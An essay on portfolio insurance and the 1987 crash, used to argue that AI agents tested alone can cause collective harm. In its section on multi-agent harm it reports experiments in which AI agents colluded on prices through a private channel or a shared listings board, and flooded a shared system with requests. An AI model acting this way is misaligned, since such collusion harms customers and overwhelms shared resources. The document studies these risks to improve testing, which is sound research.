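# Correct policies, collective disaster: portfolio insurance, the 1987 crash and the testing of AI agents

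## Rules that pass every test alone: the question and its terms

Portfolio insurance was a way to protect a large holding of shares against a falling market. An institution that used it, often a pension fund, sold as prices fell and bought back as prices rose, to keep the value of its holding above a chosen floor. By the autumn of 1987 many large American investors followed some version of this rule. On Monday 19 October the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which tracks thirty big American companies, fell 22.6 percent, and investors using portfolio insurance sold heavily as prices fell. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which President Reagan set up to investigate, put their "mechanical, price-insensitive selling" near the centre of its account.

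Other regulators were less convinced. In *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Carlson (2007) reviews the disagreement and cautiously concludes that the strategy was designed to protect each investor, but that when many investors used it at once, it may have helped make a fall in prices feed on itself.

AI agents raise a similar worry. An AI agent is a program, now usually containing a large language model, that takes actions for a user, such as placing orders, writing and running code, or dealing with other agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that one trained model can run as millions of copies. Yet developers build and test these systems in isolation.

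### The market terms

A share index measures the value of a fixed basket of shares. If an index covers two companies, one worth $90 billion and the other $10 billion, and starts at 100, it drops to 91 when the larger company loses a tenth of its value but only to 99 when the smaller one does. The Standard & Poor's 500, the index that matters most in the 1987 crash, works this way with 500 companies.

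A put option is a contract that lets its holder sell an asset at a fixed price until a set date. Suppose a share trades at $100 and an investor pays $3 for the right to sell it at $95. If the share falls to $70, she sells at $95 and has $92 after the cost of the option. If it rises to $120, she lets the option lapse and has $117. Carlson likens portfolio insurance to buying a put, because both limit the loss and leave most of the gain. But the seller of the put must pay $95 for the share even when it is worth $70, whereas a fund that follows the insurance rule has to find buyers as the price drops and accept what they offer.

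In an index futures contract, the buyer and seller agree on a level for a stock index now, and at a later date one pays the other in cash for the difference between that level and the actual one. A fund can quickly cut its exposure by selling futures instead of shares. If a fund holds $100 million of shares that move with the index and sells futures on $30 million, a 10 percent fall in the index loses it $10 million on the shares and gains it $3 million on the futures. The fund is down $7 million, as if it had held only $70 million of shares. Most portfolio insurers traded this way. According to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, several of the big vendors had no access to their clients' shares and could trade only futures.

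Index arbitrage spread the selling from the futures market in Chicago to the shares in New York. The *Futures Glossary* of the CFTC, the American futures regulator, defines arbitrage as buying and selling equivalent things in different markets at the same moment to profit from a gap in price. If heavy selling pushes the futures down to 294 while the shares in the index still stand at 300, an arbitrageur buys the futures and sells the shares. Leaving interest and dividends aside, he has locked in 6 points, because the two prices must meet when the contract expires. His trades support the futures price and push down share prices, even though no insurer has sold any shares in New York.

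That leaves liquidity and price impact, on which most of the argument turns. Futures Fundamentals, an educational site, defines liquidity as the ability to trade orders of any size quickly without moving the price much. Price impact is how far a sale of a given size does move it. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use a simple formula for it in a simulated market of AI traders:

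new price = old price + δ × (net purchases ÷ number of agents)

Here δ (delta) is small in a deep market, where there is plenty of liquidity, and large in a thin one. In a market with 1,000 agents, a price of 100 and a δ of 2, the price falls by 0.002 if only one agent sells one unit, but drops to 98 if all 1,000 do. In a thin market with a δ of 20, a lone seller still moves the price by only 0.02, but all 1,000 selling together take it to 80. A test with only one seller would record almost no price impact in either market.

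The Task Force said investors had relied on an "illusion of liquidity". The market could absorb any one investor's sales, but not everyone's at once. Prices can also collapse with little trading. The Task Force reported that only 3 percent of publicly traded American shares changed hands during the market break, while the value of all of them fell by about $1 trillion. The latest sale sets the price of every share, including those whose owners never sold.

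### Policy, specification and test

A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation. A portfolio insurer's policy set the proportion of shares to cash mainly according to the level of the market, using computer models based on the theory of options. A specification states what the policy is supposed to do, such as keep the portfolio above the floor and let it share in any rise. An AI agent's policy comes from the model's training and the agent's instructions rather than being written out in full, so testers learn about it by watching what the agent does. The developer still has some specification in mind, and the tests compare the agent's behaviour with it.

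A single-agent evaluation tests one agent in an environment without the other agents that run its policy. The simplest example would be to run the insurance rule over twenty years of recorded prices, which its sales cannot change, and check whether the portfolio stays above its floor. A test against a thousand simulated traders is also a single-agent evaluation if none of them uses the same policy as the agent being tested.

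A population test puts many agents in one shared environment and measures the outcome for the whole group. In the market example, the tester would let the agents' own orders set the price and would record how far the market fell, as well as whether each fund stayed above its floor.

### What "correct" can mean

People can mean different things when they call the insurance rule sound or an AI agent aligned, and much of the confusion about 1987 comes from mixing up those meanings.

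In the narrowest sense, a policy is correct if the agent carries out its rule as written. For example, if the rule is to sell $5 million of futures when the index reaches 290, the agent places that order when the index reaches that level. Bugs and disobedience violate this kind of correctness, and ordinary software testing is good at finding them.

A more demanding standard is that the policy delivers the promised result so long as prices do not react to it. The designers of portfolio insurance could show this mathematically, but the condition involves more than one assumption. Rubinstein (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash*, says every such program needs low trading costs and prices that move continuously, so that there is time to sell at each level on the way down. The crash undermined both. By his account, most programs still kept their minimum return, but many did worse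 than their users had expected. The policy met this standard both before and after the crash, but the market in which it had to run had changed.

Another question is whether the policy serves its user given what everyone else does. In the earlier example of a thin market, each of the thousand agents might have a rule to sell one unit when the price touches 99. A fund that tests the rule by itself sees the price fall to 98.98. If all the funds run it, the price falls to 79, and any fund that still has something to sell must sell it there. With that many others on the same rule, the fund might have done better to buy a real put option or to hold fewer shares from the start. Other traders may also respond to the policy. The Task Force found that in October 1987 the prospect of more selling by the insurers encouraged aggressive trading institutions to sell ahead of them.

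This last kind of correctness depends on the population as well as the policy, so nobody can judge it from the policy alone. It also doesn't guarantee a good outcome for the group. Once all the others are selling, selling may be each fund's best remaining option, yet they can all end up poorer than if none had sold.

### How sound agents do harm together

A group of agents may be unsound even if each agent in it is sound by whichever of these standards one prefers. Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that a group need not have the safety properties of its members and may have dangerous capabilities that none of them has. How this happens depends on whether one agent's action reaches the others through a shared environment, influence or collusion.

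In the 1987 pattern, agents affect one another through a shared environment. They share a price or a stock of some resource, and each changes it a little for all the others, even if they never communicate. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes AI agents that draw on one energy reserve. Each withdrawal serves the agent that makes it, but similar withdrawals by the rest run the reserve down. The failure comes from the cumulative effect, not from any single action. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) has a cruder example. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that queried the system thirty times a second to get their jobs through. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

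Hammond and colleagues note that decisions can become correlated through a common cause as well as through messages, so agents that do not communicate can still move together. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) lists the likely common causes for AI agents: they read the same inputs, or they run on the same underlying model and so fail in the same way. In 1987 the shared input was the level of the market, and the shared model was a hedging calculation. The closest AI counterpart is probably the setting of *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026), in which agents for large numbers of private investors run on a few language models and put the same market data through the same steps. Their combined orders move prices, and each agent then uses the new prices to check its risk.

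Acting alike does not have to cause harm. Ross and colleagues found that their AI traders kept the simulated price closer to its true value as long as the traders had accurate information. Problems arose when every trader read the same misleading commentary.

Agents can also change one another's minds. Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, placed a committed minority that always argued for one decision in a population of language-model agents. Alerts that received almost identical judgments from an isolated agent led to sharply different collective outcomes. Such influence does not require an adversary. *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (2026) adapted classic visual experiments from social psychology and found a systematic bias towards the group's opinion. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*,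 found that interaction can magnify individual models' biases or even overturn their preferences, and that the effect does not grow in proportion to group size. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options and scattered the decisive facts among them. With most of its models, the groups picked the better option in 17 to 36 percent of episodes, whereas a single agent with all the facts picked it nearly every time.

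Some evidence, however, suggests that language models are less prone to herding than people. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) cites an experiment in which Hansen and Lee gave language models a herding test first run on finance professionals. The models followed their private signal 61 to 97 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 percent for the humans. This is reassuring about agents influencing one another but much less so about shared environments, because a thousand copies of one model can act independently and still all place the same sell order.

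Collusion, finally, is unwanted cooperation, usually secret, that harms someone else. Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a pricing game, where they had the same costs and each sought its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round three. Without a direct channel, they still used a public board of listings to match one another's prices to the penny.

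The public board is harder to classify, because there the sellers colluded through a shared environment. It still differs from 1987 in that sellers who match prices all profit, at their customers' expense. A portfolio insurer gained nothing from the other insurers' sales and would have been better off if they had done something else. The subject here is the shared environment without communication or agreement; influence and collusion are discussed only where an experiment mixes them with it.

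In much of the AI evidence, a bad collective result might come from a flaw that was already in each agent. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that individual alignment does not guarantee group alignment, but concedes that none of the studies it cites on the point showed the agents to be perfectly aligned before they interacted. The 1987 case is clearer because the designers wrote the rule down, so anyone can check what it was meant to do for one investor.

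AI developers mostly test one agent against its specification, and Anderson finds hardly any multi-agent tests in the documents they publish with new models. How could an evaluation detect, before deployment, a harm that appears only when many agents run the same policy, and what would testers have to include in the environment and measure?

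## The hedging rule called portfolio insurance, 1976 to 1987

Hayne Leland, a finance professor at the University of California, Berkeley, had the idea for portfolio insurance during a sleepless night in September 1976, according to the South China Morning Post, which cites Peter Bernstein's book *Capital Ideas*. The theory he needed was in a 1973 paper by Fischer Black and Myron Scholes, which showed that a trader can reproduce an option by holding a mix of the share and cash and adjusting it as the share price moves. Shiller (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions as Factors*, dates the invention of portfolio insurance from that paper and finds the first use of the name in its present sense in a 1980 article by Leland.

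Leland worked on the idea with a Berkeley colleague, Mark Rubinstein. In October 1979 John O'Brien, who developed financial products for the broker A. G. Becker, heard them explain it at a symposium. Becker thought it too complex to sell, so O'Brien proposed that the three of them start a firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Leland O'Brien's Image Marred in 'Meltdown'* (1987). Leland O'Brien Rubinstein Associates, or LOR, opened in February 1981 with O'Brien as its only full-time employee. A month later Becker gave it $500,000 to manage as a test. In June the companies Honeywell and Gates each put in $10 million of pension money. Trading in index futures began in 1982, and the professors adapted the rule so that clients could sell futures and keep their shares. LOR's breakthrough came on 30 March 1984, when Manville, a building-materials company, put its whole $350 million pension fund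 into the program.

Competitors followed quickly, because the option theory was public. Bookstaber (2017) recalls in *The Crash of 1987* that he led Morgan Stanley's effort and ran programs for Chrysler, Ford and Gillette. By his account, LOR sent its clients hedging instructions at the start of each day, and the clients did the trading. In *Portfolio Insulation*, a memo to his employer, Prudential Insurance, Jacobs (1983) observed that Kidder Peabody and Wilshire were selling the same basic method as LOR under different names.

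### Why institutions wanted it

A pension fund that wanted this protection could not easily buy it. Abken, in *An Introduction to Portfolio Insurance*, written at the Atlanta Federal Reserve just after the crash, explains that exchange-traded index puts lasted nine months at most and came with only a few exercise prices. They also let the holder exercise early, a right the fund would pay for but did not need. Buying a separate put on each share would cost much more than insuring the whole portfolio because, as Jacobs pointed out, the ups and downs of different shares partly cancel. Constan, in *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, adds that puts with exercise prices well below the market cost more than their theoretical price, so a homemade put looked cheaper.

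Investors also had more and more to protect, as the Dow rose from 777 in August 1982 to 2,722 in August 1987. In *Jacobs Blames Portfolio Insurance*, Jacobs says that vendors used a new accounting rule on pension disclosure as a selling point. Portfolio insurance also encouraged pension managers to take more of the risk it was meant to cover. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms found that those who adopted the strategy typically put more of their money into shares, because they expected to get out quickly if the market fell sharply.

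### Copying a put

Suppose a fund holds one share and a put that lets it sell the share for $100 in a year. At the end of the year it has either the share or $100, whichever is worth more. Rubinstein (1985), in *Alternative Paths to Portfolio Insurance*, listed three properties of this kind of protection in its true form: it has no chance of a loss, its return depends only on the final value of the underlying portfolio, and no other strategy with those two properties has a higher expected return.

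If nobody will sell the fund that put, the fund can copy the insured position with shares and cash. In the simplest possible market, a share costs $100 today and will be worth either $120 or $80 in a year, and cash earns no interest. A share plus the put would be worth $120 or $100, a difference of $20. A share alone varies by $40, so the fund needs only half a share, which will be worth $60 or $40. Adding $60 in cash brings the total to $120 or $100, the same as the insured position. The half share and the cash cost $110 today, and the fund can work this out without knowing the odds of a rise or a fall.

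Real prices can take many values, so the fund divides the year into short steps and repeats the calculation at each one. Rubinstein had developed this method with John Cox and Stephen Ross, as the University of California's *Mark Rubinstein* notes. As the steps become very short, the result approaches the Black–Scholes formula:

share + put = S × N(d₁) + K × e^(−rT) × N(−d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2) × T] ÷ (σ × √T)

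d₂ = d₁ − σ × √T

S is the current price of the share or of one unit of the index. K is the exercise price of the put, which is the floor at the end. T is the time left in years, r is the yearly interest rate, and σ (sigma) is the volatility, meaning the standard deviation of the share's yearly returns. N(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. ln is the natural logarithm, and e is its base, about 2.718.

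The right-hand side of the first equation gives the fund's holdings: N(d₁) of a share, with the rest in cash, usually Treasury bills (short-term government debt). The fund holds almost only shares when the price is far above the floor, because N(d₁) is then close to 1, and almost only cash when the price is far below it.

Take a starting price of 100, a floor of 100, volatility of 16 percent, one year to run and no interest. Then d₁ is 0.0128 ÷ 0.16, or 0.08, and N(0.08) is 0.53. If the price changes soon after the start, the rule gives these holdings:

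| Price | d₁ | Shares held |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 105 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| 95 | −0.24 | 0.40 |
| 90 | −0.58 | 0.28 |

As the price falls from 100 to 90, the fund sells a quarter of a share, or about 2.5 percent of the insured value for each 1 percent fall. A fund of Manville's size, with $350 million, would sell about $9 million after a 1 percent fall. A fund that used futures instead would keep the whole share, sell futures on 0.47 of it at the start, and raise that to 0.72 by the time the price reached 90.

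The example leaves out the cost of the put. The copy requires $53.19 in shares and $53.19 in cash, a total of $106.38, so a fund that owns only one $100 share is $6.38 short. In practice it would accept a lower floor or insure less than a full share. Either way, it gives up some of the gain in a rising market.

The rate of selling also changes over time. With one month left and the price at 100, the same formula requires selling about 8.6 percent of the insured value for a 1 percent fall. Bookstaber describes a related effect in October 1987, when each further drop required a larger adjustment as the market brought programs closer to their floors.

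A fund could protect a floor more crudely by holding only shares and selling them all when its value fell to the floor. Grossman (1987), in *An Analysis of the Implications for Stock and Futures Price Volatility*, gives an example that shows why insurers mostly avoided this. An investor has 100 shares at $10 and a floor of $900, and the price moves up or down by 10 percent twice. Suppose it ends at $9.90. Under the crude rule, he ends with $900 if the price fell to $9 first, because he sold everything then, and $990 if it rose to $11 first. If he copies the put instead, he starts with about 69 shares, cuts to about 34 after a fall or raises to about 97 after a rise, and ends with $962 either way.

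### The constant-proportion variant

By 1986 a simpler rule was available, called constant-proportion portfolio insurance. It uses no option formula:

amount in shares = m × (portfolio value − floor)

The investor chooses the multiplier m. A fund with $100 million, a floor of $80 million and an m of 3 starts with $60 million in shares. If shares fall 10 percent, it loses $6 million and is $14 million above its floor. It should now hold $42 million in shares but still has $54 million, so it sells $12 million.

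This rule needs no estimate of volatility and no end date. Its floor holds unless shares fall by more than 1/m, here a third, before the fund can trade. It still sells shares after every fall and buys them after every rise, so the market has to absorb the same kind of trades.

### What the rule assumes

The mathematics works only if prices move continuously. If the price in the example drops from 100 to 80 with no chance to trade on the way, the 0.53 of a share is worth about $43. The cash is still $53, so the fund has $96, which is below its floor.

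The fund must also know the volatility, or how much prices will vary, over the coming year. Abken calls this the greatest obstacle to valuing an option, because nobody can observe it in advance. If volatility turns out to be 32 percent instead of 16, the average cost of copying the put in the example roughly doubles, from $6.38 to about $12.70. A fund that copies a put learns this cost only along the way, whereas the owner of a real put pays a price fixed at the start.

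Trading also has to be cheap, and if a fund uses futures, their price has to stay close to that of the shares. Neither condition held perfectly, even in quiet markets. According to Carlson, insurers ran their models periodically and traded in batches. They did this because updating their hedges continuously took time and money. Abken adds that they used a good deal of judgment about volatility and timing.

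Finally, the formula takes S as given, with no term for sales by the fund or anyone else. It therefore holds only if the combined sales of everyone following the same rule at the same time are too small to move the market.

A vendor with one client's account could test the rule by replaying it over recorded prices or by trying it with real money. The tests would have checked some of these assumptions much more thoroughly than others.

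| Assumption | Replay over recorded prices | Trial with one client's money |
|---|---|---|
| Prices move without gaps | Yes, for gaps in the record | Yes, for gaps during the trial |
| The fund knows the volatility | Yes | Yes, for one period |
| Futures track the shares | Yes, if the replay uses futures prices | Yes |
| Trading is cheap | No, the tester picks the cost | Yes, for orders of that size |
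| Sales do not move the price | No, the record cannot respond | Hardly, the orders are too small |

The last row is the one that matters for the crash, and a longer price record or a more careful trial of one account would not have changed it. Becker's 1981 test used $500,000, so it could show only whether LOR's instructions worked for that amount.

### How vendors tested and advertised it

The rule performed well in tests on historical data. Abken applied it to each calendar year from 1974 to 1986 with floors of −5, 0 and +3 percent, adjusting the portfolio daily. In 1974, an uninsured index portfolio lost 25.9 percent, while one insured with a zero floor gained 2.2 percent. In 1986, a good year for stocks, insurance with the same floor reduced the gain from 19.7 percent to 9.4 percent. Across all thirteen years and all three floors, no insured portfolio finished more than 1.7 percentage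 points below its floor.

The vendors' own tests were of the same kind. Jacobs was a competitor and a persistent critic, but his *The Marketing of Portfolio Insurance and the Magnification of Market Risk* (2001) quotes much of LOR's advertising directly. One advertisement called the product "a guaranteed equity investment" and gave a hypothetical result for the ten years to 1981, in which a dollar would have grown to $1.89 in the S&P 500, $2.18 in Treasury bills and $2.61 under LOR's rule. Jacobs objects that shares did worse than Treasury bills in that decade, so any strategy that held a lot of cash would have looked good.

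Jacobs had made the same objection in a trade newspaper on 22 August 1983, using a test that covered a much longer period. He calculated that a dollar put into the S&P 500 in 1928 would have grown to $104.25 by the end of 1982. With insurance that limited each year's loss to 5 percent, it would have grown to $52.36, or $36.97 after trading costs. In 1933, an investor following the rule would have sold all the shares early in the year and lost 5 percent, while the market went on to gain 54 percent.

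O'Brien replied a month later in a letter to Pensions & Investment Age, *Research questioned* (1983). He called the article's thesis, method and conclusion "absolutely wrong". He wrote that an uninsured investor who started in August 1929 would have had 17 cents on the dollar by June 1932, whereas even in Jacobs's replay the insured account never lost more than 5 percent in a year. He also said that most of the shortfall came from 1933 and that Jacobs had not tested LOR's version of the rule.

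Both men had a point about what insurance was worth to one investor, but they did not debate what would happen if a large part of the market bought it.

The sellers disclosed some of the risks. Jacobs quotes a 1981 article in which Rubinstein and Leland acknowledged that a sudden jump in prices could leave no time to adjust the portfolio. In a lecture years later, Rubinstein said that LOR's contract had a footnote on page 18 warning that the system would not work in such a market. He said the firm had left it off page one partly because it did not expect such jumps. These caveats covered jumps that came from outside, but not the chance that the insurers' own orders might help cause one.

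### How much money followed the rule

Interest in portfolio insurance grew slowly at first and then very fast. Shiller searched a database of business periodicals and found no more than one reference to it in any year from 1980 to 1983, six in 1985, 41 in 1986 and 36 in 1987 before the crash. He compares this pattern to the early stage of an epidemic. He also thinks much of the strategy only formalised older habits, such as cutting one's losses.

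Nobody kept an official count of how much stock was hedged with portfolio insurance. Constan, who worked on the Task Force's staff, puts the total at $60 billion to $90 billion in October 1987. The Los Angeles Times put it at $61 billion by that summer, and Abken reports estimates of $60 billion to $100 billion. The figures for LOR alone vary even more. The newspaper counted $6 billion that the firm managed directly and $24 billion that clients ran on its system, while Jacobs, citing LOR's regulatory filings, gives $54 billion in early 1987.

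By any of these estimates, insured portfolios were a small part of all pension assets, as Abken notes. But if $60 billion to $90 billion had all followed the rule in the worked example, a 1 percent fall would have required sales of $1.5 billion to $2.25 billion. Actual programs had different floors and end dates, so these figures are only a rough guide to the scale.

### Who saw the problem coming

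The earliest clear warning is in Jacobs's memo of 17 January 1983, written when LOR had been in business for less than two years. If a large number of investors used the technique, he wrote, "price movements would tend to snowball". Investors would buy as prices rose and sell as they fell, pushing prices further in the same direction. He gave the point one short paragraph near the end, between an objection about investors' tastes for risk and another about inflation, and left it out of the article he published that August.

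The vendors saw part of the problem as they grew. Leland later said that LOR had never expected to become big enough to affect prices, and that he and his colleagues began to worry as more money came in. By late 1986 Kidder Peabody was announcing large orders for LOR in advance to give buyers time to gather, a practice it called sunshine trading, although exchange rules against prearranged trades limited it. According to Jacobs, Rubinstein recalled discussing with Leland before the crash whether LOR should announce its own trading needs.

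On 11 September 1986 the S&P 500 fell 4.8 percent, a smaller drop than in the 1987 crash, and people disagreed about the cause. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American stock market, blamed changed views of the economy. According to the summary of their study in *Stock Index Futures and Stock Market Activity in October 1987*, they thought strategies that used index futures had added little to the size of the fall but may have made it happen faster. Rubinstein later said that trading by portfolio insurers had contributed to the fall.

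Sanford Grossman, a Princeton economist, gave the most developed warning in a paper he presented at a Columbia University conference in June 1987. He argued that the price of a real put carries information. If many investors want protection, puts become expensive. The high price discourages some buyers, and other traders can see from it that they should keep money ready to buy shares in a fall. A copied put has no market price, so neither group gets the signal. An investor who used the strategy might "find his own strategy infeasible" if a substantial number of others were doing the same.

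Grossman did not call the strategies bad or say that they had already made prices more volatile, and he described his remedies as answers to a problem that might never exist. He suggested measuring how much selling a fall in prices would set off. Exchanges could collect the orders that investors planned to place at lower prices and publish the totals. Anyone who copied a put could take part without revealing much, because such trades reflect no private information about what shares are worth.

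On 12 October 1987, a week before the crash, the *Wall Street Journal* reported concerns that portfolio insurance "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks" in a falling market (quoted in Carlson).

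## What the insurers and the market did in October 1987

The fall began on Wednesday 14 October with two pieces of news. At 8:30 a.m. the government reported an August trade deficit of $15.7 billion, about $1.5 billion more than investors had expected. Traders sold dollars and bonds, and the yield on the 30-year Treasury bond rose above 10 percent for the first time in two years, which made shares less attractive. The same morning, members of a House of Representatives committee announced a bill to end tax benefits for corporate takeovers, and shares in likely takeover targets collapsed.

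The Dow lost 44 points in the first half hour. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, which had records of individual trades from the exchanges, attributes that drop to traders and institutions reacting to the news. Insurers sold futures later, and their sales were the main source of another 45-point fall around midday. The Dow closed down 95 points.

On Thursday morning many insurers were still making the sales that Wednesday's fall called for. Some ran their models throughout the day, but others ran them only after the close and traded the next morning. Waiting saves money when prices bounce up and down, because the fund avoids selling and then buying back, but it costs a lot when prices fall for several days in a row. The Dow lost 57 points on Thursday, nearly all of them in the last half hour, and 108 on Friday, its largest one-day point loss until then.

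By Friday's close the Dow had fallen about 10 percent in three days. The Task Force estimated that a typical program called for selling more than 20 percent of a portfolio after a fall of that size, close to the quarter of a share in the earlier worked example. Programs varied widely. Of seven pension funds that gave the Task Force details, two would have sold half their shares and three would have sold less than a tenth.

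By the lowest estimate, $60 billion of assets were insured, so the 20 percent figure means that insurers should already have sold at least $12 billion. They had sold less than $4 billion. One client had followed its adviser's instructions exactly since Wednesday, and over the weekend the adviser told it to sell 70 percent of its remaining shares on Monday. The Task Force calls this an extreme case, but it shows that a fund could follow the rule exactly and still have to make an enormous sale the next trading day.

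### How a sale in Chicago reached New York

Most insurers sold S&P 500 futures on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. When their selling pushed the futures below the index, index arbitrageurs bought futures and sold the underlying shares. They sent their sell orders through DOT, the New York Stock Exchange's computer system for delivering orders to specialists. A specialist was the dealer in charge of trading in a particular share, and was supposed to keep trading orderly, buying with his own money if necessary. If sell orders kept arriving faster than buy orders, he lowered the price. Once enough specialists had done this, the index fell to the level of the futures.

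The records show that three insurers sold $265 million of futures between 11:00 and 11:30 on Friday morning. In that half hour, arbitrageurs bought futures and sold $183 million of shares, which was 18 percent of the New York Stock Exchange's volume, and the Dow fell 30 points.

An arbitrageur profits only if he can sell the shares quickly and knows roughly what price he will get. On Monday it became difficult to sell quickly or to predict the price.

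### Monday 19 October

Tokyo fell 2.5 percent overnight, and London was down 10 percent by midday. In Chicago, a few insurers sold almost $400 million of futures in the first half hour. In New York, almost $500 million of sell orders were waiting in DOT before trading began, and many specialists did not open trading in their shares because there were so few buyers. According to Carlson, shares in 95 companies, which made up 30 percent of the S&P 500's value, had not begun trading at 10:00. The published index used Friday's prices for them, so it stood far above the futures.

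Arbitrageurs knew that many shares had not opened but still believed the gap between share and futures prices was large. Many sold shares at whatever price they could get and put off buying futures, which they expected to become cheaper. When the shares opened much lower, the gap almost disappeared. From about 10:50 the arbitrageurs rushed to buy futures before they lost more money, and prices rose for about an hour. The CFTC's *Final Report on Stock Index Futures and Cash Market Activity* (1988) later estimated the gap using a substitute index designed to remove the out-of-date prices, and concluded that a significant part of the morning's gap had been an illusion.

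Insurers resumed selling and overwhelmed the rally. Between 11:40 and 2:00 they sold about $900 million of shares and about $1.3 billion of futures, which was 41 percent of futures volume excluding the market makers' own trades. The Dow fell almost 9 percent and the futures 14.5 percent. Shortly after 1:00, a news report that the SEC chairman might discuss a brief trading halt gave investors another reason to sell, because they feared being unable to sell if the market closed.

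By then DOT was falling behind. Over the day it received orders for 396 million shares, of which 112 million went unexecuted, and reports of some completed trades arrived more than an hour late. Arbitrageurs who bought futures could no longer tell what price they would get for the shares, so many stopped trading around 2:00. This relieved some of the selling pressure in New York, where the Dow climbed back to 2,000 by 2:45, but it removed a major group of buyers in Chicago while the insurers were still selling.

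Insurers sold another $660 million of futures in the last hour and a half, and the futures dropped to 20 points below the index. Such a gap would normally attract arbitrageurs, whose trades had carried the insurers' selling to New York all morning. Their absence that afternoon made the declines worse in both Chicago and New York. The gap also made shares look expensive, which discouraged potential buyers. The Dow lost almost 300 points in the last hour and a quarter and closed at 1,738, down 508 points or 22.6 percent. The S&P 500 futures finished down 29 percent.

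### The General Motors pension fund

The General Motors pension fund, which had a $33 billion portfolio, was one of the biggest sellers on Monday. Wells Fargo Investment Advisors ran its insurance program. The Task Force does not name the fund, but its account of one client matches what the magazine Financial History (2018) reports about General Motors.

In the first hour the client sold futures, as it had on earlier days. Around 10:30 it began selling shares as well, because the low futures price made it better to sell shares. Insurers who could trade only futures had to accept the futures price. Wells Fargo sent thirteen orders to New York of two million shares each, worth about $85 million an order and almost $1.1 billion in total. The Task Force notes that an investor who traded $10 million on a normal day counted as active.

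For one fund this was a sensible way to get a better price, but it also sent the selling to New York without an arbitrageur in between. Orders of this kind, most of them from insurers, came to $2.3 billion on Monday, compared with $1.7 billion of share sales by index arbitrageurs. Both went through DOT, so the insurers who avoided the futures market added to the load on the system that arbitrageurs needed to keep prices in the two markets in line. The General Motors orders alone were about 7 percent of all the shares sent through DOT that day.

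At about 2:00 the orders stopped. According to one account cited in *Financial History*, Wells Fargo still had 27 million shares to sell for General Motors, after selling 26 million. The fund's manager, Gordon Binns, never talked about the decisions he made that afternoon.

### Tuesday and the Federal Reserve

Monday's losses created an immediate need for cash. Anyone who trades futures must keep a deposit, called margin, with a broker and add to it when the position loses money. The brokers pay the exchange's clearinghouse, which collects from the losers before it pays the winners. Carlson puts the clearinghouse's margin calls on Monday at about ten times their usual size. To pay them, brokers had to borrow from banks that were already worried about lending so much to the securities industry.

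At 8:41 on Tuesday morning the Federal Reserve announced its "readiness to serve as a source of liquidity", meaning it would supply the financial system with cash. It bought securities to put money into the banking system, and the rate at which banks lend to each other overnight fell from over 7.5 percent to around 7 percent. Its officials also phoned senior New York bankers to urge them to keep lending. Citicorp's loans to securities firms reached $1.4 billion that day, up from the usual $200 million to $400 million. Carlson thinks these efforts were vital to opening the markets on Tuesday.

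Arbitrageurs could not bring futures and share prices back into line because the New York exchange had barred its member firms from using DOT for index arbitrage on their own account. The Dow rose almost 200 points in the first hour, but insurers sold almost $900 million of futures in that hour, and few arbitrageurs were buying. Between 10:00 and 12:15 the futures fell 27 percent. At their lowest they implied a Dow of about 1,400, while the actual Dow was just above 1,700.

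The Chicago Mercantile Exchange suspended trading at 12:15. With most insurers cut off from the market and no futures price to alarm buyers, the Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes. It fell again when the futures reopened. A series of announcements by large companies that they would buy back their own shares finally turned it around, and it closed up 102 points.

### How much the insurers sold

The totals below come from the Task Force's figures. The percentages exclude market makers, who trade for their own accounts on the exchange floor. Wednesday's percentage was calculated from the Task Force's data.

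| Day | Change in the Dow | Futures sold by insurers | Share of futures volume | Shares sold by insurers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wed 14 Oct | −95 | $530 million | about 6% | no figure |
| Thu 15 Oct | −57 | $965 million | 9% | $257 million |
| Fri 16 Oct | −108 | $2.1 billion | 17% | $566 million |
| Mon 19 Oct | −508 | $4 billion | over 40% | $1.75 billion |
| Tue 20 Oct | +102 | $1.75 billion by 12:15 | 40% (whole day) | $698 million |

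Elsewhere the Task Force puts Monday's share sales a little higher, at just under $2 billion from three insurers, or about 9 percent of the New York exchange's volume. Three insurers also sold $2.8 billion of futures. Insurers made up over 40 percent of Monday's futures volume excluding market makers, but 21 percent including them. Much of the later argument about the crash depends on which of these percentages people use.

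The sales in the table add up to about $12.6 billion. The Task Force estimates that the formulas required sales of $20 billion to $30 billion over the same few days. So insurers made very roughly half of the required sales, and less after subtracting their purchases. On Tuesday they bought more shares than they sold.

### Did the strategies work as specified?

Rubinstein's account is that most programs kept their minimum return, but Jacobs told Pensions & Investments (1997) that portfolio insurance "universally failed to protect its floors". Nobody seems to have published a count of how many clients ended below their floors, so the disagreement can't be settled with numbers. But "universally" is too strong, because at least two funds said they were fully protected.

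The manager of a $65 million mutual fund sold by Kidder Peabody told the Los Angeles Times that he had followed LOR's strategy and moved entirely out of shares on Friday 16 October. A $230 million fund at Merrill Lynch reported that its money was intact. But San Diego Gas & Electric's $350 million pension fund, which used an LOR program meant to limit losses to 5 percent, lost between 17 and 20 percent.

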